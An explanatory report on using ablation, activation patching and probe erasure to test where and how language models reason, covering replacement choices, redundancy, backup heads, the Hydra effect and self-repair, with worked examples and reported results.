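# Ablation and Causal Tests as Evidence for General Reasoning in Language Models

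## General reasoning, capabilities and the parts of a language-model system

In ablation studies and related causal tests, a researcher removes part of an artificial intelligence system, or overwrites what that part computes, and measures how the system's behaviour changes. Researchers use these tests on large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to help find out which part of a system produces a given ability. Reasoning is hard to test this way because a system can reach a correct answer in many ways.

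Suppose a system receives three facts about a queue: Amy is in front of Bob, Bob is in front of Carol, and Carol is in front of Dan. A user asks whether Amy is in front of Dan, and the system answers yes. Which part of the system produced that answer, and could the same part solve a problem of the same form about the weights of four parcels?

The system may have answered without chaining the three facts together. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, build tests from ordering problems like this one and point out that a question about the two ends of a queue allows a shortcut. Amy appears in only one fact, which places her in front of someone, so she must be first. The other two facts are not needed. This shortcut would give the correct answer even for a queue of a thousand people. But a crude version of it would fail on whether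 Carol is in front of Bob, because it would answer yes on the grounds that Carol is in front of somebody.

### What a capability is

A capability is what a system can do reliably over a stated range of tasks and conditions. Researchers often leave out the range. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes, people tend to treat a good score on a mathematics benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, as a general ability in mathematical reasoning.

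*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a computable definition of a capability. The definition uses a distribution of questions, a distribution of prompts to put them in, and a score. The capability is present if the average score stays significantly above a baseline and small changes in wording make no difference. What counts as having the capability therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of distributions. For example, ordering four people in a queue and ordering a thousand items under any relation are different capabilities, and a system may have one without the other.

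Failures also need careful interpretation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model that may fail because of the prompt's format or a limit on output length to a child who may fail a psychological test because she misunderstood the question. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) account for such failures by defining a capability as something a model has if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they treat language models as non-agents, and most of their paper is about what could stand in for trying.

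Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, define reasoning as drawing conclusions from existing information. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) lists kinds of inference, including deductive, causal and analogical, and confines its definition to observable behaviour. General reasoning also requires that the steps used to draw conclusions keep working when the content, wording and domain are new. It therefore depends partly on how an answer is produced, which outputs alone cannot fully establish. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this limit in their own method. One rule covers an endless family of problems, so a finite test can expose a failure but cannot certify the competence, and a failure does not reveal its internal cause.

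### Three claims behind one right answer

People who say that a system reasons usually make three claims without separating them. The accuracy claim is that the system gets right answers over some range of problems. The procedure claim is that it gets them by a procedure that generalises. The location claim is that this procedure is in an identifiable part of the system.

This division resembles an older one by David Marr, which Keller and Eisenmann (2026) recall in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Marr proposed that fully understanding an information-processing system means understanding the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical substrate that carries out the procedure. Language models are unusual by this standard because engineers know the hardware and can write down every matrix multiplication, but nobody wrote down the procedure that training produced.

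The accuracy claim can be true even if the procedure claim is false. Chan and colleagues warn that a base model, one trained only to continue text, can produce valid conclusions as by-products of word patterns. For example, the valid continuation of "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" is C. A rule that uses no logic also gives C: list the terms so far, drop every term that has occurred twice, and output what remains. But the same rule gives C for "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", where that conclusion does not follow.

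Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) state in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations. One may rely on robust features of the problem and the other on brittle shortcuts.

The location claim and the procedure claim can also each be true without the other. A procedure that generalises well might be spread over hundreds of components, so that no small part carries it out. Or a researcher might find the single part on which an answer depends, and that part might implement the shortcut about who stands in front of somebody. Finding where a computation happens is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the computation is general.

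### Components inside the model

A component is any part of a system that a researcher can remove or alter separately. Identifying a model's components requires following a text through the model.

The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann describe a tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Almost all current language models share this design, called the transformer.

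The *residual stream* is the running vector at each token position, which every layer takes in and adds to. A layer has two blocks, an attention block and an MLP block. If h is the vector that enters the layer, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. By the last layer the stream is the initial token vector plus everything that every block has added along the way. This is convenient for experiments, since a sum splits into its terms and a researcher can take one term out. The convenience has a limit: later blocks take the altered stream as their input, so their own terms may change as well.

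An *attention head* moves information between token positions, and each attention block contains several heads working in parallel. A head computes how much weight to give the current position and each earlier one, then copies a transformed version of the information there into the current position's stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the parameters that determine where a head attends from those that determine what it carries over. If "baseball" appears earlier in a sentence, attention can shift the vector for "bat" away from the animal meaning.

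An *MLP block* (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of units, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back into the stream. One set of weights determines which pattern in the stream activates a neuron, and another determines what the neuron then adds to the stream. MLP blocks mostly transform information and supply stored facts, while heads mostly route information.

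Researchers study *directions* as well as individual neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. An activation is the output that a component computes on a particular run, and a direction is a fixed vector in the space of possible activations. Researchers use how far the current activation extends along a direction to measure how strongly some concept is present, and they subtract that portion to remove the concept. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation in some settings, with known counterexamples. A *circuit* is a small set of components and their connections that a researcher proposes is responsible for a behaviour.

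### Components around the model

Harding and Sharadin define a model narrowly, as the function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. They treat the tokenizer, the procedure that picks the next token, hidden prompts, content filters and plug-ins as background conditions. This definition works for comparing models under matched conditions. It is too narrow for deciding what solved a problem, because something in the background may have solved it. This report therefore uses the wider term *language-model system* for a trained model together with these background components.

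The system may produce a *chain of thought*, the text that a model writes before its final answer. Each written token becomes input for the next, so the text can store intermediate results outside the model. In the queue problem, a line such as "order: Amy, Bob, Carol, Dan" can hold a result that the model would otherwise have to compute internally. Developers now train reasoning models specifically to write such text.

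*Sampling* picks each next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can receive different answers on different runs. *Voting* runs the model many times and returns the most common answer, which can improve accuracy without changing the model. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly on 60 per cent of runs and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 runs is correct about 98 per cent of the time.

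*Tools* are external programs that the model can call. If the system writes a ten-line sorting program and runs it, an ordinary interpreter sorts the queue. The model translates the sentences into code, which may well be the harder part. The *harness* is the software that prompts the model, runs its tools, and checks or selects its outputs. A harness that discards answers until one passes a checker can make the system reliable even if the model is often wrong, at least for problems where checking is easy.

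### Measuring, removing and swapping

To show that a component matters, a researcher needs a measure that changes when the component is changed. A model's *logits* are the scores it assigns to candidate next tokens. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the results. One such measure is the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", it could be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

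Of the common measures, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most, meaning the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. Components add to the residual stream, and their contributions affect the logits roughly linearly. By contrast, the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Taking a difference also cancels irrelevant effects. For example, a component that merely promotes city names raises the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" equally, so the difference between them doesn't change. The measure can mislead, though, because it rises whether an intervention lowers the wrong answer's logit or raises the right one's. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits too.

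*Ablation* means removing a component, or replacing its output with an uninformative value such as zero or an average, and measuring the change in behaviour. In an invented example, a researcher sets one attention head's output to zero, and the logit difference for the Colosseum prompt falls from 4 to 1. The head contributed something, but it is less clear what, because activations on this prompt also encode that the sentence is in English and that it states a location, and the ablation may have destroyed any of this information.

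*Activation patching* tests what information a component carries by copying its activation from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, a researcher might run the model on "The Louvre is in" and store the output of one MLP block. Then she runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which differs only in the landmark, and overwrites that block's output with the stored one. Suppose the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris" is 4 on the unpatched Colosseum run, −4 on the Louvre run and −1 on the patched run. The swap has moved the answer 5 of the 8 units towards Paris, so the block evidently carries information about the landmark. If the stored run had used an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same swap would have tested whether the block carries information about the prompt's language.

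The choice of the two prompts determines what the experiment tests. For syllogisms, Chan and colleagues describe a pair in which "All B are C" becomes "All Q are C", which breaks the link between the premises and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

### From correlation to causal tests

An easier way to look inside a model is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's activations. Suppose a probe can correctly predict from the activations in a middle layer whether Amy is in front of Dan. This doesn't by itself show that the model works out the order by that layer and then uses it to answer.

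The probe's success does not show that the model uses the order to answer. Later layers may never use the information, which could be left over from earlier processing. The probe may also have detected something correlated with the order, such as which name comes first in the text. A flexible enough probe could even compute the order from the three facts, all of which are still present in the activations. Researchers can partly guard against this by training the same kind of probe on random labels and comparing its accuracy. A large gap is good evidence that the information is there. To test directly whether the model uses it, researchers can change the information and see whether the answer changes.

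Interventions of this kind can answer four questions about a component:

- Necessity: does the behaviour fail when the component, or the information it carries, becomes unavailable?
- Sufficiency: does the component, kept or restored while the rest is disabled or corrupted, bring the behaviour about?
- Specificity: does intervening on the component affect the ability in question much more than other abilities?
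- Generality: does the component do the same job when the content, wording and domain are new?

Barez and colleagues define numerical scores for necessity, sufficiency and specificity, along with a check that an effect survives paraphrase. Passing the paraphrase check is not enough to show generality. A researcher who has found the component a model uses to conclude that Amy is in front of Dan still has to replace the people with parcels and "in front of" with "heavier than", and then intervene on the same component again.

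## Necessity: what removing a component shows

Ablation is the usual test of whether a component is necessary for a behaviour. Write a(x) for the component's normal output on prompt x, ã for the value that replaces it, and F for the measured result, such as a logit difference. The effect of the ablation is

ΔF = F(ã) − F(a(x))

Zhang and colleagues present the drop in performance after an ablation as a way to determine whether a component is causally necessary. That inference assumes that the replacement itself does no harm and that it removes the component's information, and either assumption can fail.

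### Four ways to replace an output

A researcher cannot simply leave a component out. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so every ablation has to write something in its place. There are four common choices:

- *Zero ablation* replaces a(x) with 0. How does the model perform if the component adds nothing to the residual stream?
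- *Mean ablation* replaces a(x) with μ = E[a(X)], the component's average output over a set of prompts X. How much does the model rely on the way this output varies from prompt to prompt?
- *Resample ablation* replaces a(x) with a(x′), where x′ is another prompt drawn at random from the set. It is activation patching with a random second prompt. How does the model perform if the component's output is a normal one that belongs to the wrong prompt?
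- *Optimal ablation* replaces a(x) with the constant a\* = argminₐ E[L(M(X; a), M(X))]. Here M(X) is the full model's prediction, M(X; a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. How well could the rest of the model do if this component supplied no information about the prompt?

A component's measured importance can depend on what replaces its output, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model's logit difference equals one component's output plus 2. The component outputs 4 on the prompt under study, 3 on average, and 1 on another, randomly drawn prompt. The logit difference is 6 without ablation, 2 with zero ablation, 5 with mean ablation and 3 with resample ablation. If importance is measured as the drop in logit difference, the component's importance is 4, 1 or 3, respectively.

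The resample result would approach 1 if the researcher averaged over many prompts, because this invented model is linear. Optimal ablation would also give 1 if L were the squared difference between scores, because the mean is the constant that minimises squared error. Real models are not linear, so the methods can disagree even after averaging.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, explain the gap between the zero and mean results by splitting a component's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. In the example, the output of 4 is an average of 3 plus a deviation of 1. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation.

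Whether the average should count depends on what the researcher wants to know. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the chosen prompts and keep whatever is constant. Suppose every prompt in the set is a queue problem about four people. The average output can still indicate that the prompt is an ordering problem, but not who is in front of whom. If the set also contains recipes and poems, mean ablation also removes much of the information that the prompt is an ordering problem. A mean-ablation result therefore means little unless the researcher reports which prompts were averaged.

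### Harm from unfamiliar values

Some components never output anything close to zero on real text. Replacing such a component's output with zero gives later layers a value they never received in training, and their response may have nothing to do with the missing information.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small network. Its activations consist of four numbers, and only four combinations occur naturally: (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 on all four natural activations. The third number is always 1, so it carries no information about the input. But setting it to zero in (1, 0, 1, 0) makes the unit output 1,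 and the network's score rises from 0.25 to 1.25. Mean ablation would leave the third number at 1 and change nothing. Grant and colleagues built the network to criticise a different intervention, which adds a vector to the activations, but zero ablation is enough to show the problem.

Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) to reduce this kind of harm. They distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the prompt, which is what the researcher wants to measure. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information. The replacement may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with the other components' outputs and produce activations unlike any in training. Resample ablation can cause both kinds of spoofing, even though each value it inserts is normal by itself.

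Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage than the optimal constant. The expected loss under any such method is an average of the losses from the individual replacement values, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. The optimal constant carries no more information about the prompt than the other replacements do, so any damage beyond the optimal figure must come from spoofing.

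One comparison of ablation methods used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 33.0 per cent as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resample ablation and 11.1 per cent as much as zero ablation. On this task, almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation of a typical component therefore came from using zero as the replacement value.

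Optimal ablation has no formula for its constant a\*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and search by gradient descent, which takes more compute. Some spoofing may remain, since every possible constant may convey some information to later layers. A constant tuned on one task can also carry information common to all the prompts in that task, as a mean can.

### How much the choice matters in practice

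Whether a component's output is replaced with zeros or with its mean sometimes matters very little. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablations of the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Performance on GSM8K dropped 40.6 per cent with zeros and 36.3 per cent with means, a difference well within the variation between runs.

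*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests when zero and mean ablation will give similar results. The study ablated the units that respond most to grammatical agreement, such as that between subject and verb, and compared the performance drops from the two methods across many kinds of grammatical contrast. In five of the seven models, the drops correlated at 0.988 or above. The average activations in those models were close to zero, so both methods set the units to nearly the same values. In GPT-2, whose average activations often differ from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

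Reasoning tasks also make it hard to find a sensible set of prompts to average over. Park and colleagues studied a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, looking for "reasoning heads", which are active on competition problems in this model but not in the model it was trained from. In a pilot on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), mean ablation of five reasoning heads cut accuracy from about 60 to about 50 per cent. Mean ablation of five heads specific to the earlier model had the same effect. Park and colleagues attributed this to the varied length, meaning and stage of reasoning of their prompts, which make a faithful average hard to construct, and used zero ablation instead.

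Zero ablation did separate the groups, but removing the reasoning heads did not cause the largest drop. AMC accuracy fell from 66.2 to 59.0 per cent without the reasoning heads, to 53.0 without the earlier model's heads, and to 0 without a group of heads that the researchers had found with trivia questions. In the larger 7B version, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent. Park and colleagues sensibly interpret a large drop under zero ablation only as evidence of necessity under complete removal. These results give little reason to think that what they call reasoning heads are more necessary for hard mathematics than the other heads they removed.

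### Whether the information is gone

An ablation can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving in place the information it was supposed to remove. This is a particular risk when the component is a direction. A researcher trains a probe to predict some quantity from the activations h, takes the direction ŵ that the probe uses (scaled to length 1), and subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

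This is zero ablation of a single direction. Researchers commonly take a large drop in accuracy afterwards as evidence that the model depends on the quantity, and little or no drop as evidence that it does not.

Jiang (2026) added a step to this procedure in *Refit the Probe*, training a new probe on the ablated activations. If the ablation removed the quantity, the new probe should do worse.

Jiang used three artificial tasks in which the right answer at each position depends on everything before it. In Parity, the model reports whether the number of 1s so far in a string of 0s and 1s is odd or even. In S₃, it tracks the arrangement of three objects through a series of swaps and rotations. In Dyck-2, it reports how many brackets are currently open in a string with two types of bracket. The main experiments trained four-layer models from scratch, using the transformer and four designs that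 process a sequence by updating a running state (Mamba, Mamba-2, LSTM and GRU). Each combination of design and task was run with four random seeds. Jiang also fine-tuned pretrained models, mainly Mamba-130M and the transformer Pythia-160M.

The fresh probe recovered its accuracy in every combination Jiang checked. In the transformer's first layer on Dyck-2, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the ablation. In Mamba's last layer on Parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. Removing every direction the original probe used, rather than just one, did not change this result.

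Jiang explains the result with an example in two coordinates. Let y be the quantity, and suppose the model stores it twice, so that h = (y, y), but the probe uses only the first coordinate. The ablation then gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can recover y perfectly from the second coordinate. The model's accuracy collapses if its later layers use the first copy, and does not change if they use the second, even if the model depends on y completely. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because y was available throughout.

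The experiments showed both patterns. On Dyck-2, removing one direction reduced the models' accuracy by close to a third, while the refitted probe lost no accuracy. On Parity and S₃, the same kind of ablation reduced accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent.

### Erasing a quantity from a layer

To remove both copies of y, a researcher can repeat the procedure. *Iterative nullspace projection*, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced as a way to remove information such as gender from word representations, works as follows:

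1. Train a linear classifier W to predict the quantity from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the nullspace of W, the set of vectors v for which Wv = 0. The classifier can now extract nothing from them.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and project again.
4. Stop when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common answer.

In the two-coordinate example, the first round gives (0, y) and the second gives (0, 0).

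Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, uses grammatical information. They erased a grammatical property from its representations and measured how well it could still predict words. Removing many directions does damage regardless of what they encode, so they also removed an equal number of random directions as a control. BERT's accuracy was about 94 per cent with the words visible in the input. It fell to 61.9 per cent after they erased coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), but only to 89.7 per cent after the random removal, so BERT evidently used part-of-speech information.

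The result was different for phrase boundaries. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.3 per cent for always guessing the most common answer, but erasing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues examined, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much erasing the property lowered BERT's accuracy.

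Jiang applied the same test to the artificial tasks and reported relative drops:

relative drop = (clean accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance)

A relative drop of 1 means the model scores no better than chance. If a model scores 98 per cent on Parity, where chance is 50, a relative drop of 0.71 would lower its score to about 64.

Iterative projection reversed the conclusion about Parity. In the pretrained models, removing the probe's single direction at the layer where the probe was most accurate had lowered performance by at most 3.6 per cent in Pythia-160M and 0.02 per cent in Mamba-130M. Iterative projection produced relative drops of 0.71 and 0.89, while removing random subspaces with the same number of directions produced drops below 0.03. The small models showed the same contrast on Parity and S₃, with drops between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of model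 and task, and at most 0.039 for the random controls. The exception was Mamba on Parity, where the drop was 0.46. One of its four seeds showed no drop even though the erasure had reduced the probe to chance, so that model could still solve the task without the linearly readable answer at that layer.

The Dyck-2 results show why the random control matters. In the small models, the procedure reached its limit of 100 deleted directions in layers only 128 wide. Deleting these directions caused a relative drop of 0.93 in the transformer, but deleting 100 random directions caused a drop of 0.59. The contrast is much clearer with 32 directions, where the drop was 0.83 for the procedure's directions and 0.04 for random ones.

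These results are good evidence that a near-zero drop after removing one direction says little about necessity. They are weaker as measurements of how much a model needs a quantity:

- The largest model in the ablation experiments has 410 million parameters, and the tasks in those experiments are formal puzzles rather than reasoning in ordinary language.
- Erasure in the pretrained models was mostly incomplete. Only 4 of 16 runs brought the probe down to chance within the limit of 256 directions, and on Parity a fresh probe could still reach 0.635 in Mamba-130M. Jiang therefore treats those drops as lower bounds.
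- Results varied widely between seeds. The standard deviation for Pythia's drop of 0.71 was 0.35.
- The random subspaces matched the number of directions, but not how much the activations vary along them. Jiang did match this variation in the single-direction tests, where the controls cost almost nothing.

Linear erasure can also leave information that a nonlinear classifier can recover, and removing more directions does not fix this. After Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from word representations, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0 per cent. Transformer layers are also nonlinear, so they could in principle use the remaining information. Projection also sets activations to zero along every direction it removes, so, like zero ablation of a head, it can produce activations unlike those the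 model normally produces.

### What a necessity claim has to report

Researchers who claim that a component is necessary should state the type of ablation they used and, if the replacement values come from other prompts, which prompts. "Removing this head lowers the score by 20 points" is incomplete without that information. If zero and mean ablation give very different results, researchers should report both, because the difference may come from removing the component's constant output or from the zero itself disrupting the model.

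The claim also needs a matched random control, in which the same ablation is applied to the same number of randomly chosen components or directions. In the GSM8K experiment, zeroing the five selected heads reduced performance by 40.6 per cent, while zeroing five random heads reduced it by 6.0, so the selection clearly mattered. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean ablation reduced performance by an average of 7.88 per cent for the selected units and 5.82 for random units. Without the control, a reader might attribute the whole 7.88 per cent drop to the specific units selected. Even a large gap between selected and random components does not show that a component serves reasoning in particular, since ablating it may reduce performance on other tasks as much.

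If the claim is about information rather than a particular head or block, the researcher has to check that the ablation removed that information. For a linear probe, this means refitting the probe once on the ablated activations, and the report should give its accuracy next to the drop in performance. Researchers should also be cautious in interpreting a small drop after removing a whole component, because other components may have compensated.

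Finally, the researcher should measure the drop on prompts that were not used to choose the component. Suppose someone ranks a thousand heads by how much removing each one hurts performance on fifty problems. Some of the top heads will have mattered only by chance on those fifty, and testing them on the same problems will exaggerate their importance. The syntactic agreement study avoided this by selecting units on 500 sentence pairs and measuring the damage on another 500.

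## Redundancy: when other components make up for the one removed

Suppose a model's logit difference on some prompt is 4, and all of it comes from one attention head. A second head, in a later layer, contributes 0. When a researcher removes the first head, the second starts to contribute 3, so the logit difference falls only to 3. Removing the second head alone changes nothing. A researcher who tests heads one at a time would conclude that the first matters a little and the second not at all, and would miss that removing both brings the logit difference down to 0.

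The second head is a *backup component*, meaning that its contribution appears or grows when another component is removed. A component's *direct effect* is what it adds to the result while all other components' outputs stay fixed. Its *total effect* is how much the result changes once later components have responded to its removal. For the first head, the direct effect is 4 and the total effect is 1. Ablation usually measures the total effect.

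### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found backup heads while working out how GPT-2 small does the name-completion task that Li and Janson later used to compare ablation methods. One prompt begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", so the right continuation is the indirect object, "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple procedure could do this task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

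The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups:

- *Duplicate token heads* attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has already occurred.
- *Previous token heads* and *induction heads* work together to produce a similar signal by a longer route.
- *S-inhibition heads* carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the next group's attention away from "John" (S stands for subject).
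- *Name mover heads* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.
- *Negative name mover heads* also attend to names, but lower their logits.
- *Backup name mover heads* take over the copying when the name movers are gone.

The last group of heads was unexpected. To check for copies they had missed, Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, using mean ablation. The logit difference dropped by only 5 per cent. They then searched the ablated model for heads that now affected the output directly, and selected the eight with the largest effect.

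Only four of these eight heads behaved much like name movers before the ablation. Of the others, two attended equally to both names, one attended more to "John", and one seemed to copy the subject of the clause. So a model can keep its score after an ablation even though the procedure behind that score has partly changed.

### Completeness and minimality

A circuit may match the full model's performance and still omit backup components. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, and answers correctly if either one works. C₁ alone performs as well as the whole model, but it is only half of the mechanism.

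They therefore proposed two further criteria. Let M be the model, C the proposed circuit and K a set of components to remove, and let F be the average logit difference that the remaining components produce. *Completeness* requires the incompleteness score

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

to be small for every K inside the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the full model should respond alike to the same damage. C₁ fails this test when K is C₁ itself, because nothing of the circuit is left while the model still has C₂.

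*Minimality* requires every component v in the circuit to matter under some condition. For each v there must be a set K for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. A component of C₁ makes no difference while C₂ is working, but it passes once K includes C₂.

The GPT-2 circuit did reasonably well on minimality, since every component changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value under some condition. Completeness is harder to check because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole groups gave small incompleteness scores, but a greedy search that built K one component at a time to maximise the score found sets that scored up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups and mostly had no obvious interpretation. Removing the same components could therefore affect the circuit and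 the full model very differently, even though the circuit included the known backups.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages robustness. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout cannot explain every case.

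McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts that test factual recall, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and removed whole attention layers by resample ablation. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer may also break later computations that use its output. Later layers can make up for the loss. For example, after attention layer 18 was removed, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. The researchers named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

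A second kind of compensation came from late MLP layers. These layers tended to lower the logit of the model's leading answer, but lowered it less after an attention layer that supported that answer was removed. In the middle layers, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

The two kinds have different implications for the removed component. Suppose an early component adds 4 to a logit and a later one reacts by subtracting 3, for a net of 1. Removing the early component also removes the reaction, so the logit falls from 1 to 0. The direct effect is 4 and the total effect is 1, as in the example with the backup head. But here no other component has taken over the early component's function, and the small drop correctly measures the two components' combined contribution.

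### Compensation on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether compensation also occurs on ordinary text when a researcher removes a single head. They defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 loses all of it and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

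Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was partial and very uneven. When the same head was removed, later components could make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another. Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation was unlikely, and identified two mechanisms that contribute.

One mechanism is *LayerNorm*, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the transformer computes the logits. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division magnifies whatever remains, including other components' support for the right answer. By a rough estimate, this restored around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. The compensation is a side effect of the arithmetic, and zero ablation can make it especially strong. Zero-ablating one head in a small model sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even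 though the head had been supporting that token.

In the other mechanism, parts of the model that normally oppose the removed component's effect do so less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues had seen this in whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda traced much of it to a few neurons at a time, although the neurons varied from prompt to prompt.

They also considered why models have backups. Perhaps several heads can do the same job, and the first one to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. In support of this, GPT-2's backup name movers began to move names too when they were given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. However, induction heads and previous token heads did not seem to have backups.

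### Opposition before the ablation

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that self-repair has a single explanation. According to the paper, later components already respond to the removed component's signal in the intact model, usually by counteracting it, and ablation reveals this response rather than triggering it.

To test this, they varied the strength of the signal instead of simply deleting it. Their prompts ask a model whether a statement is true or false, and each statement has a partner with the opposite answer. In each model they identified a *core* of one or two neurons that accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the model's preference for the correct verdict. If a core neuron's activation is a(x) on a statement and a(x′) on its partner, let m be the midpoint of the two and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). The *dose* λ sets the activation to

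a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its partner's value, and at λ = 0 it carries no information about which statement the model is reading.

Replacing the neuron's activation with a value v is the same as setting λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, so any ablation of the neuron is a dose. Suppose the activation is 6 on "The Colosseum is in Rome" and 2 on "The Colosseum is in Paris". Zero ablation gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does. On the false statement it gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the neuron's usual signal. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but not on every prompt. For one of GPT-2's name movers, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40 per cent of prompt pairs.

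Ahmad and colleagues then measured later *directions*, here meaning neurons and similarly small units that each write a fixed vector to the residual stream. A direction's contribution E is the amount by which the model's margin for the correct verdict falls when they replace that direction's activation with its value on the partner statement. They propose that, for doses between −1 and 1,

E(λ) = own + γλ

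The constant "own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal. The slope γ is how much the contribution changes per unit of dose. If γ is positive, the direction passes on the core's signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a relay. If γ is negative, the direction is a *counterweight*, and its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens.

One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has the fitted line E(λ) = −0.33 − 0.73λ on true statements, where λ is the dose. In the intact model (dose 1) it contributes −1.06, which counts against the correct verdict. It contributes −0.33 at dose 0 and +0.40 at dose −1. The contribution changes at a steady rate with dose, but a researcher who saw only the first and last values might think the neuron had been recruited to help.

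The experiments covered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) followed the law, meaning that their slopes were reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted most of the variation at ½ and −½. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted these intermediate doses better, so the relation isn't exactly straight. But the responses were smooth, which counts against a switch that turns on only after serious damage.

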